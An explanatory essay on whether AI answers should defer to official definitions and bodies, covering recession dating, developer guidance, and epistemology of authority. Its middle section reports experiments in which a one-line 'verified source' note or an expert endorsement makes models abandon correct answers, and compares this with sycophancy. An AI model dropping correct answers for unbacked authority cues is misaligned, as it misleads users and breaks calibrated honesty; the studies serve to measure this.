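# Deferring to official and institutional definitions in AI answers

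## What does it mean for an AI answer to follow an official definition?

Many factual questions contain a word that an official body has defined, such as "unemployed", "recession" or "terrorist organisation". The answer depends partly on the facts and partly on whose definition the speaker uses. People mostly choose a definition without noticing, by following whoever taught them the word. An AI system also has to choose. It can answer by the official definition, attribute that definition to the body that issued it, or use a different one. Deferring to an official body means giving its definition or judgement weight because of who issued it.

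A customs dispute shows how the definition can decide the answer. In 1886, importers named Nix brought tomatoes into New York from the West Indies. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10 per cent duty on vegetables and let fruit in free. Hedden, the collector of the port, charged the duty, and the importers paid under protest and sued to get it back. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court sided with the collector. The justices accepted that tomatoes are botanically fruits, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But nobody had shown that traders used "fruit" and "vegetable" in a special sense, so the court applied the ordinary meanings, under which tomatoes are vegetables because people eat them with the soup, fish or meat and not as dessert.

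A tomato is a fruit in botany and was a vegetable under the tariff. These statements seem to conflict only because they use the same words in different senses. A biology student and a customs broker could ask an assistant the same question and need different answers.

### Three kinds of official statement

Official bodies make statements of quite different kinds, and the grounds for accepting them differ too.

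A *status-creating decision* is an official act that makes something the case within a system of rules. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, the pronouncement makes them married, so there is no earlier fact to check it against. The philosopher John Searle called such acts declarations in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). An ordinary statement is supposed to match the world, and an order is supposed to get someone to change the world to match the words. A successful declaration does both, because saying the thing brings it about. Firing an employee and declaring war are other examples. A declaration succeeds only if there is an institution with its own rules and the speaker holds the right position in it, so a passer-by can't fire a clerk by saying "you're fired".

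Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, extended this into an account of institutions in general. Its central idea is the status function, which a person or thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. Unlike a pocket knife, which cuts because of its physical structure, a twenty-euro note can be used to buy lunch only because people accept it as money. Rules that assign status functions usually take the form "X counts as Y in context C".

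*Realism and Human Kinds* (Amie Thomasson, 2003) works out what this means for error. Everything anyone believes about the nature of gold could be false, because that nature doesn't depend on what people accept. By contrast, on Thomasson's analysis, a thing is money if and only if there are some conditions such that (a) people collectively accept that whatever meets those conditions is money, and (b) the thing meets them. A society can't be wrong about the conditions in (a) in the way it can be wrong about gold, because its acceptance makes them the conditions. It can still be wrong about (b). For example, a good forgery may circulate for years without ever being money. People who don't take part in the acceptance, such as foreign visitors, can also be completely wrong about the conditions themselves.

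An institution therefore can't be wrong about the statuses it creates, but it can be wrong about the facts on which it bases them. Searle treats judges and umpires as a special case because their declarations contain a factual claim. If the umpire calls a runner out, the runner is out for the purposes of the game, even if the fielder missed the tag. The umpire could even be lying, whereas a government can't lie in declaring war. A conviction likewise makes a person guilty in law and asserts that the person did the deed, which may be false. Institutions accept this risk because the argument has to end before the prisoner can be jailed or released. Justice Robert Jackson, concurring in the Supreme Court's *Brown v. Allen* (1953), described the justices as "infallible only because we are final", and thought that a still higher court would overturn a substantial share of their own reversals of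 state courts. Similarly, the ruling in *Nix v. Hedden* settled what the importers owed, but it rested on a claim about how people talk, which the court took as common knowledge and could have got wrong.

A *measurement convention* is an agreed rule for counting or classifying. For instance, statistical agencies generally count people as unemployed only if they have no job, could start one and have recently looked for one, so someone who has given up looking is not counted. No investigation could show that this is the true boundary of unemployment. On Searle's account, defining a term is a declaration, a statement that makes something so by saying it, and in that sense the agency's definition cannot be false. It can still be a bad choice if it misses what most users of the figure want to know, or changes so often that nobody can compare one decade with the next. The same is true of the definition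 astronomers voted for in 2006, which excluded Pluto from the planets. Most people who use such words could not state the rule and mean by them whatever the specialists mean, which philosophers call semantic deference.

A *finding of fact* is an official statement about how the world is, such as a health agency's report that a certain vaccine does not cause a certain disease. The agency may have better data and more competent staff than anyone else, which is a good reason to believe it. But if the vaccine does cause the disease, the agency is wrong, regardless of its standing or any rule of procedure.

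### "The country is in recession"

Ordinary sentences often run all three together, and this one does.

Part of it is fact. Output, jobs and incomes either fell or did not, and the agencies that measure them can be mistaken.

The definition of a recession is partly a convention, because someone has to decide how deep and how long a fall in economic activity must be. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit institute, decides. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee looks at monthly series including payroll employment, personal income and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights. It also lets an extreme reading on one criterion partly make up for a weak one on another,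 which is why the 2020 slump qualified although it lasted only two months from peak to trough. Most other advanced economies use a mechanical rule, two consecutive quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what an economy produces), as the economist Jeffrey Frankel explains in the Belfer Center's *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?* (2020).

The remaining part is status, which is easy to overrate. The US Commerce Department began printing the NBER's dates in 1961 without endorsing them, and the government publishes no chronology of its own. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department office that produces the GDP figures, now calls the designation of a recession "the province" of the NBER committee. An announcement creates an entry in the official chronology, but it does not create the recession. The committee announced on 1 December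 2008 that activity had peaked in December 2007, so Americans had been living in an undeclared recession for almost a year. The philosopher Åsa Burman (2018) reports a standing objection to Searle that an economy can be in recession without anyone in the society knowing it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that collective acceptance makes all institutional facts. The objection looks right for recessions, and the committee's practice fits it. The NBER says that it would change a past date if it concluded that the date was incorrect, although it has not done so since the committee began work in 1978.

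Separating the parts shows what people disagree about. In 2001 US GDP fell in two quarters that were not consecutive. The NBER counts a recession that year, but there was none under the two-quarter rule, even though the figures are not in dispute. Frankel points out that without a recession in 2001, the expansion that began in March 1991 would have lasted 201 months instead of 120, longer than the record expansion that ended in February 2020. In Britain, the figures changed while the convention stayed the same. The country had a recession in 2011–12 by the two-quarter rule until statisticians revised the GDP figures in 2013 and the recession disappeared. Politicians who had spoken of it in good faith turned out to have said something false.

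Neither convention is the true one, but people can argue about which is more useful. The two-quarter rule is simple and transparent, and it leaves nothing to the judgment of unelected economists. But revisions to GDP data can change which past periods count as recessions, and the rule can split one long slump into several short recessions, as it did in Ireland, Finland and Italy after the global financial crisis. The committee avoids both problems by waiting, which took almost a year on average for the ten turning points between 1980 and 2009. Howard Wall, in *How Economists Define and Determine Recessions*, adds that the two-quarter rule began as a way of applying a definition and was never meant to be one.

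### Reporting, adopting and endorsing

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the United States had a recession in 2001. An answer that relies on the NBER can take any of these forms:

- Reporting: "The NBER defines a recession as a significant and widespread fall in economic activity lasting more than a few months. Its committee lists one with a peak in March 2001 and a trough in November."
- Adopting: "Yes. By the NBER's definition, the United States had a recession in 2001."
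- Endorsing: "Yes, the United States had a recession in 2001."

An AI that only reports the NBER's view is claiming just that the NBER holds it, so the report would be true even if every figure the committee used were wrong. That makes reporting safe but sometimes unhelpful, since it doesn't directly answer the user's question about the economy.

Adopting the NBER's definition of a recession commits the speaker to more than reporting the NBER's finding does. The economy must have met the NBER's criteria, and choosing the NBER over other sources implies that its definition suits the question, though not that it is the only one that does. A listener who prefers the two-quarter rule can accept the whole answer and still say that 2001 was not a recession by that rule.

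A speaker who endorses a definition states the result as their own claim, without mentioning the definition. If challenged, the speaker has to defend both the facts and the choice of definition, and a listener who has the other definition in mind will end up believing something false about GDP.

Attribution is not always the careful option, because it can suggest doubt where there is none, as in "By the registrar's definition, they are married." When a decision that creates a status is valid and the question is about that status, the plain statement is correct. With a finding of fact, naming the agency is useful because it shows where the evidence comes from, but "the agency says the vaccine is safe" can also suggest that the matter is open when it isn't. Adopting an official definition is useful mainly with measurement conventions, where the answer depends partly on the definition and reasonable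 people use more than one.

### Why the choice matters for a language model

These assistants are language models, programs that take in text and produce more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Training* sets the model's internal numbers. Developers have the model predict each next token in an enormous amount of text and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training favour answers that people or other models have rated highly.

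The prediction task gives official text no special standing. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) points out that a judicial ruling and a forum post about sentencing are trained on with the same objective. It argues that training therefore removes what makes institutional language institutional, namely who is speaking and with what authority. That seems too strong an inference from the objective alone, because the court's name and the ruling's citations are tokens too, and a model that picks up on them will predict better. It follows only that how often a definition appears in the training text and how much authority it has are separate matters. For example, the financial press constantly repeats the two-quarter rule for recessions, so a model could easily learn it as the default even for a country whose official chronology uses another definition.

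*Retrieval* means giving the model documents, often from a web search, to use when it answers. The model can then base its answer on the NBER committee's own page, including dates the committee announced after the model was trained. But a search for "recession" may return the NBER's definition, a British newspaper's or both, so retrieval doesn't settle which definition to use.

That choice is consequential because an assistant gives much the same default to a very large number of people, each in a private exchange where nobody else can object, and usually in a sentence too short to mention the definition. A columnist who picks an unsuitable definition misleads only the readers of one column, most of whom will eventually read someone else. Some of the assistant's uniformity is good. Frankel thinks it useful that scholars and politicians all work from one chronology, and an assistant that invented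 its own recession dates would be unhelpful. But an unsuitable default will mislead all its users in the same direction, and few will learn there was an alternative.

An assistant can make two opposite mistakes with an official label. It can treat the label as proof, inferring from a conviction that the person committed the act, or from the NBER's dating of a recession in 2001 that GDP fell for two straight quarters. These labels reflect a decision or a convention, and the underlying facts still have to be checked. An assistant can also treat the label as mere opinion, telling a user that a court "considers" someone guilty, as though the sentence were not binding, or that a health agency's review of the evidence is one view among many. This ignores that some bodies, such as courts, have the power to decide a person's legal status, and that others, such as health agencies, are better placed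 to know the facts.

An answer can avoid both errors and still deliberately depart from official categories, provided it is clear about which kind of statement it is departing from. Smit and Buekens (2023) similarly reject the view, which they find implied in Searle's work, that social scientists should classify things the way institutions do. An answer can set aside a convention just by showing that another one suits the question better, but it needs evidence to contradict a finding of fact. A status-creating decision stays in force until someone with the authority to undo it does so.

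## How far do today's AI models follow official sources?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on how their models should treat official positions, and several research groups have measured how models respond when an authoritative-sounding source contradicts them. So far, most of the models tested defer to such sources much more readily than either company's guidance suggests.

### What the developers ask for

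*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave, and Anthropic uses the text in training. Under its honesty norms, Claude should express as much confidence as the evidence supports and no more, even where this puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

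This guidance is mainly about findings of fact, such as a health agency's statement on a vaccine, and much less about decisions that create a status, such as marriages and convictions.

In the 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the corresponding document for ChatGPT, OpenAI asks its models to answer factual questions with evidence-based information from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When there are several significant views, the model should describe them fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Developers who build on OpenAI's models can change this default, and so can users.

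The two texts would usually lead to the same answer, but the answers could differ when an official body holds a view that the evidence doesn't favour. Claude should then follow the evidence. A model following OpenAI's wording would still present the official view because many people accept it, and they may accept it largely because it is official. But OpenAI also tells the model to emphasise the best-supported position, so the difference is probably one of emphasis.

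OpenAI has since revised its text. An update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the whole document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. The wording above is therefore a year old, but OpenAI's general approach has probably not changed much.

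Neither Anthropic's honesty section nor OpenAI's passage on objectivity explains how to choose between competing definitions. On whether the United States had a recession in 2001, for example, the NBER is a reliable source, but so are many of the economists and newspapers that use the two-quarter rule. A model could be perfectly calibrated about every GDP figure and still have no way to choose between the two conventions. OpenAI's test of acceptance is more useful, because wide use is a good reason to adopt a convention. But it doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, and economists and the financial press may well differ.

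Askell and colleagues come closest to this problem in a remark about tarot. They think Claude can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, as long as the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice. The user can still ask what Claude thinks of tarot itself. Adopting an official definition is similar, but a question about 2001 with no other context doesn't establish which framework Claude is answering within. An unattributed "yes" might leave the user with a false belief about GDP, and Askell and colleagues separately rule out answers that mislead by implication. Claude therefore has a reason to name the definition it uses, but this doesn't determine which one it should use.

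OpenAI's Model Spec ranks sources of authority, but only for instructions. By default, instructions on a web page have no authority over the model. A model could follow that rule completely and still treat every claim on the page as true.

### When the source is all there is to go on

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested in *Whose Facts Win?* which sources models favour when they have no prior knowledge of the subject. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters location. This gave them 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions. They attributed the descriptions to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named private individuals, then asked 13 open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) which version was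 right.

Their measure compares the probability that a model gives to answer A with and without the source labels:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

Schuster and colleagues measured source preference by how much a model's probability for an answer changed when they added source labels. Suppose a model sees two unlabelled descriptions and gives the nationality in the first a probability of 52 per cent. If attributing the first to a civil registry and the second to a social media account raises that to 70 per cent, the source preference is 0.70 − 0.52 = 0.18 in favour of the registry. If the probability were 90 per cent both with and without the labels, the preference would be zero. The researchers averaged the preference over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer just for its position.

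Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings was high, averaging 0.74 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

Asking a model directly which sources it finds credible is an unreliable substitute for this kind of test. Schuster and colleagues compared the two methods in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of contrasting sources. The direct question produced a stronger preference in the same direction in 139 of them, but a significant preference in the opposite direction in 38.

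The ranking seems sensible. If nothing else is known, a civil registry is a better guide to someone's date of birth than a random account. It is more worrying that when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose a version most of the time, even with no source labels and so no basis for choosing. The smallest OLMo-2 model gave the option a probability of 0.2 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for one of the Qwen models.

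Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' ranking of sources. Repetition adds no evidence, but web searches often return many pages that copy from one another. Even a model that ranks official pages highest could therefore use a definition repeated in the press instead of the official one. Further training reduced the effect by up to 79.2 per cent while keeping at least 72.5 per cent of the models' original source preferences.

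### When the model already knows the answer

A source may contradict what a model learned in training. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, including GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. They then repeated each question with a one-line note that attributed a specific wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the models switched to that wrong answer on between 45 and 88 per cent of the questions they had first answered correctly. But Gemini-3.1-Pro gave no more wrong answers with the note than without it, so this degree of deference isn't inevitable.

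Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording of the note when testing the five open-weight models. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and the "verified" wording changed the most. A neutral factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9 per cent of answers. The models were therefore reacting to how authoritative the note sounded. But the "verified" note named no institution and gave no proof of verification, and anyone who can publish a web page can use the same word.

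This resembles sycophancy, a better-known fault in which a model agrees with a claim because the user made it. To compare the two, Kumar and Chopra attributed the same wrong answers to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. Most models followed the source more often than the user, but OLMo-2 followed both about equally.

Agreement with sources and agreement with users also seem to work differently inside the model. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Kumar and Chopra averaged these lists over prompts with a source's endorsement, did the same for prompts without one, and took the difference as the "source direction". They found a "user direction" in the same way, then removed one direction at a time while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with wrong sources by about 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users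 by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with users by 42 points and with sources by 11. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern, though the researchers couldn't separate the effects in OLMo-2.

Training a model to resist pressure from users could leave its deference to sources mostly intact. An assistant might resist a user who wrongly insists that a museum closes at six, then accept the same claim from a search result. Training it to ignore sources altogether would not solve this, because retrieval is only useful if a good source can correct the model.

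In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times with an endorsement such as "A board-certified physician thinks the answer is B", with no argument for it. Four of the endorsements were for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and the endorser's expertise rose across each set of four.

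The clearest case is a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions. Unaided, it got 54 per cent right. When a physician endorsed the right answer, its score rose to 92 per cent, and when a physician endorsed a wrong one, it fell to 19 per cent, which is worse than guessing among four options. A first-year medical student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered the score by only about 2 points but, oddly, a student's endorsement of the right answer lowered it by almost 13.

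Some of this deference is reasonable, because physicians know more medicine than first-year students, and a model that gets barely half the questions right should give a physician's opinion a lot of weight. But a swing of 74 points suggests that the endorsement was largely replacing the model's own reasoning, which would be close to what philosophers call pre-emption. When the physician was wrong, the model made more errors, and its probabilities became more concentrated, meaning it was also more confident in those errors. Askell and colleagues call for calibration, which would require the model to be less confident where it is more often wrong.

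Rank had a less consistent effect elsewhere. On the algebra questions, Qwen-2.5-14B scored higher with a misleading endorsement than with none, which suggests that its unaided score understated its ability. The gain still shrank as the endorser's rank rose, from 18.5 points with a high-school student to 11.4 with a professor. Models trained to reason at length before answering were about as susceptible to misleading endorsements as the others.

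### Authority against evidence

Official statements usually come with evidence, and ideally a model would respond more to that evidence than to the source's name. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied the evidence and the source's name separately. They had four models rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Some claims were clearly false, some exaggerated a real biological mechanism, and some were reasonable but worded in absolute terms.

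Each model then wrote a counter-claim to its own position. Qi and Lerman showed the model this counter-claim with a stated source and type of evidence. The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (level 1) to the World Health Organization, or WHO (level 4). The evidence ranged from a small, flawed pilot study (level 1) to a randomised trial at several sites (level 4). The model then rated the original claim again.

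Qi and Lerman score the change with a measure they call Trust Elasticity:

$$TE = \frac{d\,(s_1 - s_0)}{a \times e}$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the ratings before and after, $a$ is the level of the source and $e$ is the level of the evidence. The factor $d$ is +1 or −1, so that a shift towards the counter-claim counts as positive. A high score means that a model changes its rating a lot in response to a weak source and weak evidence. If a Reddit user with a pilot study shifts a model's rating three steps towards the counter-claim, the score is 3 / (1 × 1) = 3. If the WHO with a large trial causes the same shift, the score is 3 / (4 × 4), about 0.19.

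These are the averages for each type of claim:

| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Absolutist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.218 | 0.245 |
| Grok-3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.727 |

Qi and Lerman describe all four models as immune on the clearly false claims. That seems fair for Qwen but somewhat generous for Llama. Because the score is divided by $a \times e$, a model that moved one step in every one of the 16 conditions would average only about 0.27, which is almost exactly Llama's score. Llama's score on overstated claims is not much higher. Still, they report that Llama and Grok never reversed their position on a false claim, even when a high authority backed the other side.

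The experiment did not test why the models changed their answers so little on false claims. The most likely explanation is that the training text contains many refutations of these claims, so one contrary sentence has little effect, whatever its source. Three of the four models changed their answers more on absolutist claims than on overstated ones. Qi and Lerman suggest this is because a model that is challenged can switch to a more moderate version of an absolutist claim. That change may well be correct, so a high score on absolutist claims is not necessarily a fault.

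When the evidence was weak, raising the authority of the source was enough to produce larger shifts in the models' answers. To some extent, then, the WHO's name had an effect that should have required a better study.

The experiments suggest that a source influences a model less when the model already knows more about the subject. Labels shifted the models' answers about invented facts, a "verified" note overturned many correct trivia answers, and even citing the WHO did not reverse a model's view of a clearly false health claim. This is only a rough pattern, because the studies used different models and measures. The algebra results also fit the pattern poorly, since Mammen and colleagues found the models easiest to sway in mathematics.

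### What the experiments leave out

None of the four studies tested a Claude model, so they can't show whether Anthropic's guidance on calibration works. The newest OpenAI model they tested is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and OpenAI has since released newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

A more basic gap is that none of these studies tested contested definitions. They used invented facts, trivia, exam questions and health claims. For a trivia question, the experimenters know the right answer and can count each switch away from it as an error. But if a model changes its answer about the 2001 recession after reading the NBER's page, it may only have changed definitions, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wanted to know.

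The answer formats also hide the difference between reporting a source's claim, adopting it and endorsing it. Schuster and colleagues and Mammen and colleagues measured the probability of an answer letter, so the model could not name its source. Kumar and Chopra let the models write freely but scored only which answer they gave. A fair test would have to credit a model that wrote, as a careful person would, "the source you supplied says 1912, but I believe it was 1911."

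These experiments also don't separate the different kinds of official statement. The attributes in Schuster and colleagues' data include both marital status and budgets. A registry's entry for a marriage may record a decision that created the status, while an agency's figure for a budget is a finding of fact. The overall source preference averages the two, so it can't show whether models defer more where an official body has the power to decide the matter.

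Researchers could test how a model chooses between definitions directly by giving it both the NBER's page and a page that uses the two-quarter rule, then asking on behalf of different users whether the United States had a recession in 2001. A student writing about the NBER's chronology needs the NBER's definition, while someone comparing the United States with Britain may need the two-quarter rule. The researchers could score whether the model chose a suitable definition and named it, and whether it changed its answer when they repeated the less suitable page five times.

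## When is it rational to take an institution's word?

Most of those experiments counted it as an error when a model gave up a right answer because an authoritative source contradicted it. But a person who does the same may have reasoned well and had bad luck. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much weight an expert's word deserves, mostly with doctors, physicists and priests in mind. Their arguments apply fairly well to official bodies on questions of fact, but questions about what a word means work differently.

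### Reasons at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig observes that he believes countless things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational, because if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe something, B has good reasons to believe it too. B's reasons are about A, for example that A has the right training and has carried out the necessary inquiry. B may be unable to follow A's evidence even if A explains it.

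Hardwig doesn't count B's reasons as evidence for the claim itself, because hearing about A doesn't make the case for it any stronger. This seems largely a question of what to call evidence, and the calculations below treat an expert's statement as evidence like any other. But he is clearly right that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has looked into the matter.

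Thinking for oneself about everything would only produce cruder beliefs, and scientists don't do it either. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors could not have said where a given number came from. He suggests that in such cases perhaps only the group knows the result. Similarly, nobody at a statistical office has interviewed all the households and checked all the calculations behind an unemployment figure, so trusting the figure means trusting a procedure and the people who run it.

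Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to social pressure. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. If the experts disagree and ranking them doesn't settle the question, he thinks a layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on some non-rational basis.

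### Replacing one's own reasons

Hardwig's view is that a layperson may raise objections but has to let the expert rule on them. Joseph Raz gave a more exact account of this kind of deference, for political authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His *normal justification thesis* is that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. His *pre-emption thesis* is that the directive then replaces the person's own reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light without weighing the risk of a fine against being late.

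Linda Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applies both theses to belief. An epistemic authority is someone whose word gives others good reason to believe something because they are better placed to know. Zagzebski thinks I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. Their belief then replaces my own reasons, which I still have but don't weigh against it. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe that instead.

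The main argument for taking an institution's word is about track records. Suppose a layperson gets 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, an official body gets 90 per cent right, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 34 questions in every 100, and the body is right on 27 of those and the layperson on 7. If the layperson can't tell which 7, overruling the body makes their record worse on average. Raz concluded that the layperson can match the authority's record only through complete pre-emption, which means replacing their own judgment with the authority's.

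Arnon Keren objected that people can also suspend judgement, which at least avoids a false belief. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), Zagzebski replied that the authority can suspend judgement too, so the layperson still does best by copying the authority.

Keren also noticed a more relevant difference between political and epistemic authority. A political authority can create a new reason. Once a legislature tells people to drive on the left, they have a reason to do so. An epistemic authority can't give anyone a reason to believe a claim unless it has one itself, so if a health agency has no evidence about a vaccine, its announcement that the vaccine is safe gives people no reason to believe it. Wright (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues*, argues that the two kinds of authority differ too much for Raz's arguments to extend to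 belief. Pre-emption does seem much more natural for decisions that create a status. For example, a clerk who processes a valid marriage shouldn't weigh it against their own opinion of the couple.

### Weighing an authority's word

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) rejects pre-emption altogether. She thinks people should treat an expert as an adviser whose statements are evidence to weigh with everything else they know, as jurors do with expert witnesses.

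She has two good replies to the track-record argument. First, even if following the authority every time gave the best results, people could do so without setting their own reasons aside, by giving its word enough weight to always outweigh them. Second, it is better to follow the authority except when one knows it is wrong than to follow it every time. For example, a man whom the population register wrongly lists as dead should probably trust the register about his neighbours, but not about himself.

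Lackey also argues that pre-emption leaves people unable to recognise an absurd statement. Zagzebski says that a patient whose physician tells them to take 4,000 pills an hour can stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey answers that the patient can see the advice is absurd only by comparing it with what they already know, which means weighing the physician's word against their own beliefs. *Preemptive Authority* defends pre-emption by pointing out that some outrageous expert judgements are true, so sounding outrageous is not in itself a reason to reject one. That is fair, since relativity sounds outrageous to most people. But the layperson still needs a way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and it is hard to see how they could do that without their own background knowledge.

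Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, identifies a problem with deference even when the layperson and the authority agree. Suppose someone has good reasons to be 95 per cent sure of a claim, and a body that is right 90 per cent of the time confirms it. If the body's view replaces those reasons, the person's confidence falls to 90 per cent, although agreement should not lower it.

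Defenders of pre-emption reply that weighing risks counting the same reasons twice. In Raz's example, an arbitrator hears both sides of a dispute and then decides. If one party weighs the decision against the reasons the arbitrator has already considered, those reasons count once through the decision and again on their own.

This reply is right about some cases and wrong about others. That supports *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, which argues that people should not always add an authority's reasons to their own, or always replace their own with the authority's. How many of their own reasons they should set aside depends on how much of their evidence the authority has already taken into account.

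### Putting numbers on it

Suppose someone's credence in a claim is 0.7, meaning they think it 70 per cent likely to be true. An official body then denies it. The body is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the claims it assesses are true or false. If the person's reasons are independent of the body's, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 0.21$$

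Someone who pre-empts ignores the 0.7 and ends up at 0.10, the body's error rate. Both people now think the claim is probably false, but the one who pre-empts is more sure. The figure of 0.21 is right if the person has evidence the body never saw, such as an observation of their own. If the body considered the same evidence and is still right 90 per cent of the time in such cases, 0.10 is right, because 0.21 counts that evidence twice.

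Both calculations assume that the body said what it believed. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody dictated the denial regardless of the truth. If the claim is true, the probability of a denial is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. A denial is therefore about 1.7 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, compared with nine times when the body speaks freely. The person's credence falls only from 0.7 to 0.57.

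In general, let $p$ be the prior credence, $r$ the body's reliability when it speaks freely, and $d$ the probability that the denial was dictated:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{denial}) = \frac{p\,[(1-r)(1-d)+d]}{p\,[(1-r)(1-d)+d] + (1-p)\,[r(1-d)+d]}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.9$, this gives:

| Chance of dictation before the denial | Credence in the claim afterwards | Chance that this denial was dictated |
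|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 |

Even a 10 per cent chance that the denial was dictated raises the final credence in the claim from 0.21 to 0.33. But however strong the suspicion, the credence never goes above 0.7, because a denial that would have been issued anyway isn't evidence that the claim is true. People who distrust an agency sometimes believe the opposite of whatever it announces, which would make sense only if somebody ordered denials mainly when the claims were true.

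When an institution is under pressure to say one thing, its statements to the contrary also keep their full weight as evidence. If officials want a denial and the institution confirms the claim anyway, the confirmation can't have been dictated, so credence in the claim rises to 0.95, just as it would without pressure.

The last column of the table shows why it can be dangerous to set one's own reasons aside. The person had good grounds for the claim, so a denial makes them more suspicious that somebody interfered. Someone who discarded those grounds and started from 0.5 would put the chance of dictation at 0.67 instead of 0.75, and would have a credence of 0.37 in the claim. Lackey's later paper *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a related worry about experts who exploit the people who trust them. The victim's own evidence may be the best sign that something is wrong,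 but under pre-emption the victim has to set it aside.

In practice $r$ and $d$ are rough estimates. The formula also treats dictation as all or nothing, whereas an agency under pressure may only delay a report or soften its wording.

### Judging the experts

Someone has to estimate the 90 per cent, and a layperson can't do it by checking the body's answers against the truth. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between two experts who disagree:

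- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can assess expertise think of them, including any formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Arguments are hard for a layperson to use, because only a specialist can check many of the premises. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns against relying on speed and polish, which a good debater or a well-coached witness can have without knowing the subject.

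Track records avoid part of this difficulty when an expert's predictions eventually become easy to check. People can see whether it rained without understanding a weather service's models. But some official findings, such as an agency's estimate of how many deaths a chemical causes, may never be tested this way.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and compares this with a rumour that people repeat without checking. In the example above, if a second independent body with the same reliability also denied the claim, the credence would fall from 0.21 to about 0.03. If the second body copies the first, it would have repeated the denial whether or not the claim was true, so the credence should stay at 0.21. Ten ministries that repeat one international agency's report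 therefore add little to the evidence from the report itself.

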